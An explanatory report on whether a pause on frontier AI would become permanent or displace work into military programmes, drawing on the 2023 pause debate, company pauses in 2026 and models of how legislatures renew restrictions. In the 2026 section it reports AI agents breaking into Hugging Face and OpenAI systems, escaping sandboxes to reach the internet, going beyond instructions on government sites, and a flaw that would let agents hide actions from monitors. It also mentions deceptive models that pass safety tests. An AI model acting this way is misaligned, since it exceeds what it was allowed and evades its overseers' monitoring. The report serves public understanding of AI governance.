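# Whether a temporary pause on frontier AI would become permanent or move development into military programmes

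## What is a pause on frontier AI, and what are the two worries about it?

A pause on frontier AI halts or caps the development of more capable artificial intelligence, and its backers intend it to be temporary. A company can impose one on itself, a state can impose one by law, and a group of states can agree on one by treaty. Campaigners and researchers have proposed pauses of each kind since 2023, usually to give safety research and governments time to catch up. Many of the objections are that a pause would slow economic growth, delay new medicines or give up a lead to a rival. Two other worries are that a pause meant to last months might stay in force for decades, and that it might bind civilian companies while military and classified programmes took over the work.

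### What a pause would restrict

"Frontier AI" refers to the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and to the training runs that produce them. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, such as drafting a contract, writing software and tutoring a schoolchild. Pause proposals generally don't cover single-purpose systems, such as the image classifier in a self-driving car. Developers make a model by training a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. They pass a vast quantity of text and other data through the network, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the network's predictions. This process is called a training run, and at the frontier it occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model. It is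 measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication.

Compute is convenient for regulators to limit because they can count it in advance, which they cannot do with capability. *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, by the campaign group PauseAI, proposes stopping work on large general models that have more than 10^12 parameters, take more than 10^25 FLOP to train, or seem likely to exceed GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. PauseAI added the capability test to catch small but dangerous models, and it concedes that the test is tricky to apply because a model's abilities are hard to predict before training. Training methods also grow more efficient, so the same FLOP limit allows somewhat better models each year, and a cap that nobody adjusts is closer to a slowdown than to a halt.

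### Who can impose one

A company can pause its own work without anyone's consent and resume whenever it likes. *Coordinated Pausing* examines a more binding version, in which developers stop together if one of them finds that a model has sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

A pause becomes a moratorium when a law, a treaty or an agreement within a profession imposes it. A state's moratorium binds every developer in its territory who has no exemption, and it lasts until the law expires or is repealed. A treaty applies across borders, but it needs verification, the means by which each party checks that the others comply, and no single party can lift it for the rest. The broadest forms are therefore also the hardest to undo, which suggests why reducing one of the two worries may worsen the other.

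Serious proposals tend to combine laws with a treaty. Scott Alexander's essay *Pause For Thought* (2023) describes what participants in one debate broadly agreed a successful pause would involve. Governments that joined would ban models above some threshold, such as the compute used to train GPT-4, monitor high-performance chips at home to enforce the ban, and refuse to export those chips to countries that stayed out. Work on smaller models and new uses of existing ones would continue, perhaps under a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration.

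### The open letter and the forum debate

The idea reached a wide public through *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, on 22 March 2023. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted a public, verifiable pause that included all key actors, and a government moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange the pause quickly. By early May, 27,565 people had signed, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk, but the large laboratories did not stop.

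The letter's wording leaves room for the worry that a pause would become permanent, because "at least" six months sets a minimum length but no maximum. The signatories wanted the time spent on shared protocols that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", but the letter contains no rule for what happens if those protocols aren't ready after six months. The signatories also gave examples of technologies on which society had already "hit pause". Critics soon cited two of them, human cloning and changes to the human germline, as pauses with no end in sight.

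One of those critics wrote in September 2023, when Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a debate on pausing AI. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members work on risks from AI. The EA Forum's *AI Pause Debate (2023)* gathers the contributions, along with related posts from later months and years. According to Alexander, everyone who took part thought AI dangerous, yet they could not agree on what "pause" meant, whether one was possible, or whether it would help. He sorted the positions into five:

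- a simple pause of fixed length, as in the open letter, for which the organisers could find no defender;
- a "surgical" pause, which the leading developers would time for the moment just before dangerous AI and would end before their rivals caught up;
- a regulatory pause, which would last until a capable regulator was in place;
- a total stop;
- no pause at all.

How much permanence matters to a person depends on which position in that list they hold. In Alexander's example of the surgical pause, the West is on the verge of dangerous AI and China is two years behind, so the right length is a little under two years. That plan fails if the pause overruns, though someone who wants a total stop would consider an overrun closer to success.

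### The permanence worry

Matthew Barnett gave the most exact account of the outcome that worries people, which he called an indefinite pause. He described it as a set of legal restrictions that delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years compared with laissez-faire and have no fixed, predictable expiry date. By "advanced AI" he meant systems that can do nearly all human intellectual labour at a running cost of less than $25 per subjective hour. Most of the argument about a permanent pause is about a long, open-ended delay of this kind rather than a ban that lasts for ever.

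The ten years run from the date when advanced AI would otherwise have spread, not from the start of the pause. Suppose it would have spread in 2032, but a pause imposed in 2027 holds it back until 2040. The restriction lasts thirteen years but the delay is only eight, so Barnett's definition does not cover it. The definition also does not cover a twelve-year delay under a law with a firm end date. Because nobody can observe when AI would have spread without the law, two people could reasonably disagree in a restriction's eleventh year about whether it had become permanent.

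In September 2023, Barnett put the chance that society would impose such restrictions at between 10 and 50 per cent, a personal judgement for which he showed no calculation. The estimate covers three routes: an outright ban, a temporary measure that governments keep extending, and rules so strict that they amount to a ban. Only the second turns a short pause into a long one, and his reasons for expecting it start from the difficulty of ever proving an AI system safe. He gave no separate figure for that route, so it is a misreading to quote "up to 50 per cent" as the chance that a six-month pause would never end.

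Others share the concern in milder forms. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who warned early about the dangers of AI, worries that fear of it could at some point go too far. PauseAI takes this worry seriously and describes how all AI development could become taboo or illegal, leaving humanity to face other catastrophes without help that AI could have given. Alexander was torn about whether a pause could last for decades. His own model of how a pause would work implied that it could not, but governments have stifled other things, such as house-building in California, so easily that he answered "maybe".

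### The displacement worry

Displacement is the movement of restricted work to places the restriction does not cover. Nora Belrose, who argued in the same debate that a pause would backfire, expected a lot of it. In the passage Alexander quotes, she predicted that illegal laboratories would form inside the pausing countries and train on hardware abroad. She also expected that the least cautious researchers would take jobs with foreign laboratories, often without leaving home, and that governments outside the pause would try to attract the investment.

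None of those destinations is a military programme. Belrose did regard the race for advanced AI as a literal arms race, and she thought that some states would refuse to sign a treaty or would sign it and continue in secret. But much of the writing on this worry uses the word "underground" loosely, to cover both an outlaw start-up and a defence ministry. The two cases call for different evidence. An outlaw start-up hides from the state, whereas the state itself runs or pays for a classified programme and keeps its existence, content or results secret by law. The state that enforces the pause at home may therefore also be the one that breaks it.

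Armed forces were buying AI before anyone proposed a pause, and they would go on buying it during one. Growth in military AI is therefore evidence of displacement only where it exceeds the growth that would have happened anyway. Suppose a defence ministry trains models on 5,000 chips when a civilian pause begins, had already planned to reach 15,000 within three years, and instead reaches 25,000. Only 10,000 of the 20,000 added chips count as displacement, because the ministry had already planned to add the rest. If the pause idled 200,000 civilian chips, then 5 per cent of the restricted work moved and the rest stopped. The ministry's chips must also be doing the kind of work the pause restricts. A drone's target-recognition system, for example, is military AI, but a pause on frontier models would not normally cover it.

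Displacement of 5 per cent would not by itself make a pause pointless, but it could matter a great deal if that 5 per cent were the most dangerous part, or if it went ahead with fewer safeguards and no outside scrutiny. People who raise the worry are mostly concerned about this loss of scrutiny, which a count of chips does not measure.

### Both worries in one survey

Both worries appear in a survey on a related subject. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts in February and March 2025 about computer systems capable of subjective experience. Asked to rate a moratorium on creating such systems until 2040, from 1 (definitely bad) to 7 (definitely good), participants gave a median answer of 5, and only 8 of the 65 who answered thought it a bad idea. Their arguments against it included that a temporary moratorium could become permanent, that research could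 go underground and lose its safety standards, and that countries outside the agreement could pull ahead. Some were unsure whether the moratorium would stay temporary or be extended indefinitely.

This is weak evidence about frontier AI. The moratorium was on digital minds, which may or may not require a wider slowdown, and Caviola and Saad caution that their sample probably over-represents people who think digital minds are important. They also do not report how many participants raised each argument. They told participants to set aside feasibility and enforcement when rating the moratorium, so the favourable median rating does not mean participants thought displacement would be small. The survey does establish that both worries occur to people who, on balance, favour a moratorium.

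### Who answers, and who does not mind

PauseAI proposes to keep a pause from becoming permanent by stating in advance the conditions under which development resumes. Its own condition is that building provably safe AI has become possible, and that there is broad technical and democratic consensus that it has. The pause has no set length until then, and PauseAI expressly rejects the open letter's six months. It answers the worry about military programmes by arguing that frontier training is hard to hide, because governments can track chip sales and a large cluster needs a lot of electricity and specialised buildings. It adds that a ban would remove the commercial motive, but this argument applies much less to militaries than to companies, because militaries never had that motive.

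David Manheim, who also wrote for the 2023 debate, disputes that lasting restriction is a failure. He wants a moratorium to lead into strong restrictions on dangerous systems, with permanent oversight of any system whose makers cannot rigorously show that it is safe. Systems shown to be safe would go ahead. Barnett answered that he would not object to permanent rules of that sort if people knew how to write them, but that "moratorium" ordinarily means not building the technology at all until the moratorium ends. Their disagreement is therefore partly about the meaning of the word, but Manheim also conceded some of the substance. In remarks that Alexander reproduces, he said he was mostly convinced that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade, but not that a policy would survive indefinitely once everyone agreed it was irrelevant.

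The replies about displacement were blunter. One commenter on Belrose's *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) objected that she had assumed, without arguing, that international arms control was impossible.

Some people want more than Manheim does. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers on AI risk, called in 2023 for an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium on large training runs. In September 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had earlier called for a six-month pause, moved to a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across nearly all domains. The prohibition would last until there is broad scientific consensus that the work can be done safely and strong public support for it. Those are exit conditions, or tests that would end the ban, but someone who doubts they will ever be met can still sign in good conscience. Other people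 want no superintelligence on any terms and would consider a permanent pause a success. Permanence is a failure only for people who want the technology eventually and hoped that a delay would make it safer.

Unlike permanence, displacement appeals to no supporters of a pause, since even an advocate of a permanent ban loses if the work carries on in secret. People who fear permanence expect the restriction to outlast its reasons and become impossible to remove, while people who fear displacement expect it to fail where it matters most. One can believe both, as Belrose did. She thought an effective global pause unlikely, and thought that if one did come about, the machinery needed to enforce it would raise the risk of lasting tyranny. Progress outside a pause puts pressure on governments to lift it, so displacement that they can see tends to make a pause shorter. Displacement hidden from the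 public exerts no such pressure, and a law that exempted the armed forces could bind companies for decades while the restricted work continued in military programmes.

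## How long have AI pauses lasted so far?

No government has yet halted frontier training by law. The record consists of a few voluntary company pauses, all in the second half of 2026, and some government measures aimed at something other than training. Each company pause that has clearly ended lasted less than six weeks. One delay, at Anthropic, was still in effect in early December 2026.

### Two cases from 2023

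The best-known proposed pause, which an open letter called for in March 2023, never began. If the laboratories had stopped on the day the letter was published, the six-month minimum would have lasted until 22 September. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced a new AI company, xAI, in July. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he was correcting a claim in a draft of the letter rather than agreeing to pause. It is hard to tell from outside whether a company has paused or is between training runs, and the same uncertainty arose again in 2026.

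In 2023 Italy's data protection authority imposed a pause on a product, ChatGPT, that lasted four weeks. On 31 March it announced an order barring OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there in response. The authority objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data in bulk to train its models and did not check users' ages. In April it published the changes OpenAI had to make to restore the service. OpenAI explained its use of data more fully, gave people a way to object to it, and asked users to confirm their age. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, before OpenAI had met every demand, because the authority had given it until the end of September to build a proper age-verification system.

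That order did not last long, even though OpenAI could not lift it itself. The regulator had set out its demands in writing, and OpenAI could meet most of them within weeks. A condition such as proving that a system is safe is much harder to meet, because nobody yet knows what the proof would look like. The order also left OpenAI free to keep training models in the United States.

### OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026

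In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while taking a test of hacking skill. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that on 20 July OpenAI found that agents had compromised its own research infrastructure and shut down a service its training depended on.

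OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and an algorithm strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. OpenAI spent the two weeks attacking and repairing its own research environments and extending its monitoring. As a second reason for slowing down, it cited early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the level of hacking ability that its safety rules class as "Critical". The post describes the pause in the past tense, so it had apparently ended before the public heard of it.

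OpenAI's largest planned RL run stayed on hold for longer because the company first wanted to test its safeguards on smaller runs and gather more evidence that its models behaved as intended. It restarted the large run on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Neither post says when the hold began. If it began on 20 July, it lasted 39 days.

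Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued throughout the pause. After the break-in, OpenAI also stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters, then reviewed jobs individually to decide which could resume. The pause has no single end date. Many of the jobs involving Astra were still waiting to move to more secure systems on 18 August, and OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September.

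Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported on 10 August that OpenAI was pausing parts of the work on Astra but would eventually release the model. Axios thought this might be the first public example of a leading laboratory slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level and that its safeguards were good enough for release.

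### OpenAI's pause in September

The September pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) linked the pause to agents that had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites over the summer. OpenAI disclosed those searches hours before it announced the pause on 25 September. Both incidents may have contributed to the decision.

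OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place, and that it expected to pause again as AI developed. That condition includes no test that an outsider could apply and leaves the decision to OpenAI. In practice, the company set teams of agents to break out of its sandboxes, which are sealed-off areas for running untrusted programs. The agents escaped, and some reached the internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws, cut off internet access, and restarted training on 1 October.

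The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives the company's figure of 11 days for this pause, counted from the incident on 20 September. The pause lasted six days if counted from the announcement of the wider pause on 25 September.

OpenAI disclosed the restart on 23 October, in a statement covered by The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For 22 days, outsiders could have believed that the pause was still in force. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitors. OpenAI told them that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches. Their review was a pilot from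 earlier in the year, not a check on the restart. It therefore does not prove that OpenAI resumed too early, but it does suggest that outsiders still rely heavily on the company's word.

### Anthropic's pledge, and its delay

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 required stronger safeguards for more capable models and included a pledge to pause development if the safeguards fell behind. Version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, removed that pledge. Under this version, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The pledge had lasted 29 months, longer than any pause by a laboratory.

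Anthropic had also dropped an earlier commitment. In 2023 it promised to define its fourth level of safeguards before it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found in May 2025 that the company had released a model under the third level without fully meeting that promise. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision. Whatever the merits of these changes, a company can rewrite its conditions for pausing as easily as it can end a pause.

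In August 2026 Anthropic argued that it did not need to pause work on its most capable models while its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. At the end of that month it disclosed that it had paused some of its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks, and some of them stayed paused. An RL environment is a simulated setting in which a model practises tasks. Training can continue in other environments while some are paused, so the disclosure does not contradict the earlier argument.

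On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the whole industry must improve its models' capabilities more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. He wanted outside evaluators working inside each company, common limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and coordination between governments. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* noted that he did not mean that training should halt. He thought that spending an extra year or two on safety work before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

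The delay Amodei announced on 30 November was much shorter. In a passage from Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reproduced in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, he said that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as people intend) and to protect its weights, or parameters, from theft. No incident had prompted the decision.

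Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Like the pause in the open letter, the delay has a minimum length but no maximum. Amodei would not call it a pause on AI development, and in the same essay he described such a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

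The delay is also partial. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reported from the essay's notes that smaller-scale research continues and will make up some of the lost time. Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees are making the same move. It will also wait 14 days after training each new model before using it for capability research, and Amodei wants a law to require a longer wait.

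Some readers doubted that the company was giving up anything. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would spend the six weeks on later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that faking such a public statement would be risky, because someone inside would probably expose it. The transfers of staff are some evidence that the company gave something up, but they don't show whether the training schedule changed. Checking that would require access to Anthropic's plans from before the decision. Investors were not alarmed, and Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement.

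A six-week delay also forgoes more progress than it once would have. METR examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. On that estimate, a full six-week stop in late 2026 would forgo about as much progress as a twelve-week stop in late 2025. Anthropic's delay forgoes less because it is partial.

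Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied within hours. They proposed limits on how far a superintelligence could exceed human ability, which would rise in steps as a company proved it had guarded against the risks of the next step. They did not announce a matching delay. According to UA.News, they also did not explain what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

| Pause | What stopped | Length | How it ended |
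|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Nothing | None | No laboratory began it |
| Italy, March 2023 | ChatGPT for users in Italy | 4 weeks | The regulator accepted OpenAI's changes |
| OpenAI, summer 2026 | RL on its latest models meant for release | 2 weeks | OpenAI resumed smaller-scale work under stricter controls |
| OpenAI, summer 2026 | Its largest planned RL run | Up to 39 days | OpenAI restarted it on 28 August under new requirements |
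| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Some higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks or more | Anthropic resumed some and kept others paused |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | 6 or 11 days | OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found and resumed on 1 October without internet access |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Pretraining of its next model | At least 6 weeks | Due to end in January 2027, unless Anthropic extends it |

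### Why company pauses end quickly

A pause sets back the company that makes it, and the company can end it whenever it chooses. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Amodei noted that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a six-week halt could use up much of a leader's advantage. Pauses are therefore likely to be short whether or not the safety work is finished. People who trust the companies and people who think they restart too soon would both have expected durations like those in the table, so the durations are poor evidence for either view.

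Voluntary pauses are even weaker evidence about a legally imposed pause. A company under a moratorium can lobby against it or challenge it in court, but it cannot simply resume work. Matthew Barnett's definition of an indefinite pause covers only legal restrictions, so no series of voluntary pauses could meet it, however long. Italy's order was binding and it ended, but it applied to one product and listed feasible fixes. Texas's pause on approving grid connections for data centres also has a condition for ending, but it limits the growth of computing capacity and does not stop a developer from training models in its existing data centres.

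The table has little bearing on military displacement either, because within a few weeks a company's researchers and chips mostly stay where they are and a defence ministry has no time to take over the work. Some work did shift within the companies, which continued permitted research while the largest runs were on hold. Amodei says this research will recover part of the delay at Anthropic. A longer pause that restricted only the largest runs would give developers more time to find such substitutes.

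If a legislature copied OpenAI's condition into a statute, it would have to decide who had to be confident in the safeguards. At OpenAI, those people were also losing time and money while they waited. Under a statute, an official would probably decide whether to restart, and that official would take the blame for a disaster afterwards but lose little by waiting.

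## Why might a temporary pause never be lifted?

Several of the reasons for expecting a legal pause to outlast its purpose arise because developers would bear the losses from waiting while other people decided when to resume. Other reasons would apply whoever was in charge, because it is hard to know whether resuming is safe.

### Three routes to a lasting restriction

Barnett described three routes to an indefinite pause. Governments could ban advanced AI outright because people had come to fear AI in general, as they fear human cloning. They could also impose a short pause and keep extending it. Barnett's precedent was Germany's three-month nuclear moratorium of 2011, which became a full phase-out. Finally, governments could leave AI development legal but regulate it so strictly that nobody could comply. Barnett compared this to nuclear power in the United States, where building a plant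 is legal but capacity has been roughly flat since 1990, partly because regulators could keep adding requirements.

The obvious danger of a short pause is that it will be extended repeatedly, but it could also lead to a ban or to rules that are impossible to meet. A legislature might let the pause expire on schedule and replace it with a licence that no developer can obtain. Campaigners might use the time to win support for a ban. Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, already defended a ban on superintelligence when he debated Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, on the show Doom Debates. That ban would have exit conditions but no end date. Whether it would meet Barnett's definition depends on where legislators drew the line, because a ban that began well above human level would leave much of what he called advanced AI legal.

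Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, expects "ban superintelligence" to become the rallying cry after the next serious AI incident. He thinks the public could by then be so angry that interfering with AI companies would look desirable in itself, and that most of the legislators involved would know much less about AI than those who work on it now. In a paper discussed in *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, Bostrom judged that a moratorium would be less likely to become permanent if it came from technocratic calculation than if it came from a mass movement that stigmatised the whole idea. If both are right, the public anger most likely to bring about a pause would also make it more likely to become permanent.

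### The votes needed for repeal

In the United States, most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, which lets a minority block a vote. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 senators and 290 of the 435 representatives. 80,000 Hours cites these thresholds to explain why a strong AI law would be hard to pass, even after the Democrats' large gains in the November 2026 midterm elections.

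A bill to repeal a pause would face the same thresholds. Suppose 70 senators vote for a pause with no end date in the weeks after a disaster. Five years later, 25 of them have changed their minds or lost their seats to opponents of the pause. A majority of 55 now favours repeal, but the pause stays in force because the other 45 can block the vote. If the president also supported the pause, 34 senators or 146 representatives could sustain a veto.

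These rules favour whatever is already in force, so they also prevent many pauses from starting. They make a pause hard to end only if ending it requires a new law. If the pause has a sunset clause, its supporters need 60 votes to renew it each time it is due to expire, and 41 opponents can let it lapse by withholding their votes.

### What an official stands to lose

A legislature could instead leave the decision to a regulator. An official who permits a model that causes a disaster will face hearings and perhaps dismissal. If she refuses a model that would have helped chemists find a drug five years sooner, the patients who die in the meantime will never know that her decision affected them.

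An example with invented numbers shows how far this could distort her judgement. If a disaster would do society 100 units of harm and a safe release would bring 10 units of benefit, society gains on average from a release when the chance of disaster is below about 9 per cent. If the official takes 100 units of blame for a disaster but gets only 0.5 units of credit for a safe release, she does better by refusing unless the chance is below about 0.5 per cent. She would block every model whose risk fell between those two figures, even though society would gain on average from releasing it.

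The result in this example depends on the size of the disaster. If the harm to society were 10,000 and the official's own loss were still 100, society would want the risk below 0.1 per cent, and she would be too permissive. No career penalty is proportionate to the death of everyone, including the official. Asymmetric blame is therefore a good reason to expect too much caution about ordinary accidents, but a much weaker reason to expect it about the extinction risks that motivate many supporters of a pause.

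Bostrom described another way decision-makers might keep postponing the launch of superintelligence. Like a person who has resolved to swim but balks at the cold water, they might think "not today" each time the launch date arrives. This could happen even if nobody was being inconsistent. The people in charge at any time are mostly neither very old nor very ill, so it may be in their own interest to wait a few decades for safer AI, and their successors will then be in the same position. Bostrom thought competition between developers would probably prevent this, and he was more concerned about a single dominant developer or an international body with wide discretion over timing.

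### Proving that a system is safe

Barnett expected governments to extend a temporary moratorium by default, because he knew of no method for strictly proving that a new AI system is safe. Many researchers worry most that a model will hide its intentions even under close examination. A deceptive model could pass the same tests as a safe one, so passing them would prove little. Barnett doubted that developers could meet a standard of proof in decades, or perhaps even centuries, let alone six months. The same objection applies to PauseAI's condition for ending a pause, which is that it has become possible to build provably safe AI.

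Belrose argued that a pause would also slow the research needed to end it. Alignment researchers test an idea on a model, see what goes wrong and try again, and a pause in 2023 would have confined them to models no stronger than GPT-4. She pointed to the years before 2020, when the field had no general-purpose models to study and, in her view, produced little of use. A pause beginning now would leave researchers with much more capable models, which weakens the comparison, although they would still lack the systems whose safety was in question. Theoretical research could also continue during a pause on training. Reed summarised an interview that made a case for more of it, on the grounds that experiments on frontier models can approximate superintelligence only with weaker systems.

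Whether a pause is lifted largely depends on whether the legislature demands proof of safety or, like Italy's regulator, asks for changes that a developer can make. One commenter on Barnett's essay thought that a decades-long pause would be worthwhile even if it brought only a 20 per cent chance of being 80 per cent sure that AI was safe. But an official allowed to lift a pause at 80 per cent confidence would still have to accept a one-in-five chance of being wrong.

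### Why waiting can make lifting look more dangerous

Most proposals for a pause restrict training but not hardware development. Chip designers would keep improving their products, and researchers would find more efficient training methods using smaller models. This would create a compute overhang, a stock of chips and methods that developers could use all at once when the pause ends. Barnett thought that governments might be reluctant to end a pause for fear of a sudden jump in capability, and that they would become more reluctant the longer the pause lasted.

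According to Belrose, the computing power that a given sum buys in graphics chips doubled about every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, the same budget buys four times as much compute after five years. Barnett cited an estimate that, in computer vision, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every nine months. If both trends continued during a pause, a training budget would go about three times as far after one year and about 400 times as far after five. A regulator who might have risked lifting the pause after one year could reasonably refuse to after five, even if nothing had gone wrong in the meantime.

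These figures probably overstate the overhang, because both trends depended on heavy spending that a pause would discourage. A government could also raise the permitted size of training runs in steps, so that developers used what they had accumulated gradually. Barnett thought a government might do this very slowly, which he considered similar to an indefinite moratorium. Someone who mainly fears a sudden jump would consider the same schedule sensible caution. Belrose doubted that governments would manage a careful schedule, because she expected the decision to become a partisan fight that had little to do with the state of safety research.

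### People who gain from a pause

Barnett warned that people with other aims might take over a pause. Workers who feared for their jobs would have a reason to defend it, as would anyone who preferred the world as it was. Companies that already sold the best permitted models might defend it too, since a cap on new training would protect them from competitors with better models. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* warns that many versions of an international agreement tend to centralise AI development and concentrate power. A body that controlled the only permitted frontier project would lose that control if the restriction ended.

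AI developers and their investors would want the pause lifted. They would be easy to organise because they are few, have large sums at stake and know exactly what a pause costs them. Workers in exposed occupations are far more numerous but harder to organise, and many of them use AI in their jobs. Self-interest would therefore push in both directions, and it is unclear which side would be stronger after several years.

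### How renewals add up

Repeated renewal can turn a short pause into a long one, even if no one votes for a long pause. Suppose each term of the pause lasts T years, and at the end of each term the legislature renews it with probability r. The first term is certain, the second happens with probability r, the third with probability r², and so on. The expected number of terms is 1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r), so the expected length of the pause is T/(1 − r).

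A six-month pause that has a probability of 0.8 of being renewed each time it expires lasts 0.5/0.2, or 2.5 years, on average. A law with no end date that has a 3 per cent chance of repeal each year lasts 1/0.03, or about 33 years, on average. The probabilities in this table are illustrative, since no legislature has yet had to decide whether to renew a pause on frontier training.

| Type of pause | Chance of continuing | Average length | Chance of lasting more than 10 years |
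|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month terms | 50% at each renewal | 1 year | About 1 in a million |
| Six-month terms | 80% at each renewal | 2.5 years | 1.2% |
| Six-month terms | 95% at each renewal | 10 years | 36% |
| No end date | 97% each year | 33 years | 74% |

An end date shortens a pause only if it makes the pause less likely to continue. If a legislature had a 98.5 per cent chance of renewing a six-month pause each time it expired, the pause would last 33 years on average. A pause with no end date and a 3 per cent chance of repeal each year would last just as long on average.

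Constant rates are a simplification. A growing overhang could make each renewal more likely than the last, while progress in rival countries could make renewal less likely. Renewals could also become routine as legislators lost interest. The formula also treats successive decisions as independent, but one new incident could change the odds for years.

Uncertainty about the renewal rate also affects the expected length of a pause. Suppose the legislature renews each six-month term with a probability of either 0.5 or 0.95, and the two are equally likely. The pause would last one year on average in the first case and ten in the second, so its expected length is 5.5 years. Putting the average probability, 0.725, into the formula would give only 1.8 years, which is too low. A modest chance that renewal becomes routine can account for most of the expected length of a pause, even when the pause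 is quite likely to end quickly.

### What happened to laws that barely passed

Zachary Freitas-Groff, an economist then at Stanford University, measured how long policies last by tracing more than 800 state policies that American voters had narrowly approved or rejected since 1900. Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023) carried the abstract of his paper. He used referendums decided within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing, usually 50 per cent. A measure that won 50.5 per cent of the vote is probably much like one that won 49.5 per cent, except that it became law. Later differences between the measures that passed and those that failed should therefore come mostly from the vote itself. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity design.

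Passing a referendum made the policy more than 40 percentage points more likely to be in force 20, 40 or 100 years later. After a century, just under 80 per cent of the measures that had barely passed were in force, compared with just under 40 per cent of those that had barely failed. The gap shrank mostly in the first few decades, as voters and legislators adopted some of the failed policies, and then levelled off.

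The gap between the groups shows how much the vote mattered, but the survival rate of the approved measures is more relevant to whether a pause would ever end. If just under 80 per cent were still in force after 100 years, they disappeared at an average rate of a little over 0.2 per cent a year, so the 3 per cent in the table seems too high. The data cannot support the average life of more than 400 years that a constant rate this low would imply, but they do suggest that legislatures seldom repeal a policy once it is in place.

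Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023), in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, applied the same method to local votes on preserving land. Places where a measure had barely failed went on to hold, on average, about 0.5 more referendums than places where one had barely passed. Supporters of a rejected pause might likewise try again.

Freitas-Groff argued that policies persist because people's interest peaks around the vote and then fades, leaving little demand for repeal. He found no evidence that passing a policy increases support for it over time, which counts against the idea that those who gain from a pause would entrench it. He also cited research in which presidents revoked executive orders even more rarely, although a president can do that alone, so veto points may explain less of the persistence than they seem to.

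A pause on frontier AI would probably remain in the news. In Freitas-Groff's data, policies that affected more people directly, or that had received more coverage before the vote, were somewhat less persistent. National Prohibition in the United States, which directly affected millions of drinkers, is a famous exception to the general pattern of persistence. It was written into the Constitution, so repeal required another amendment, but the country repealed it in 1933, after less than 14 years.

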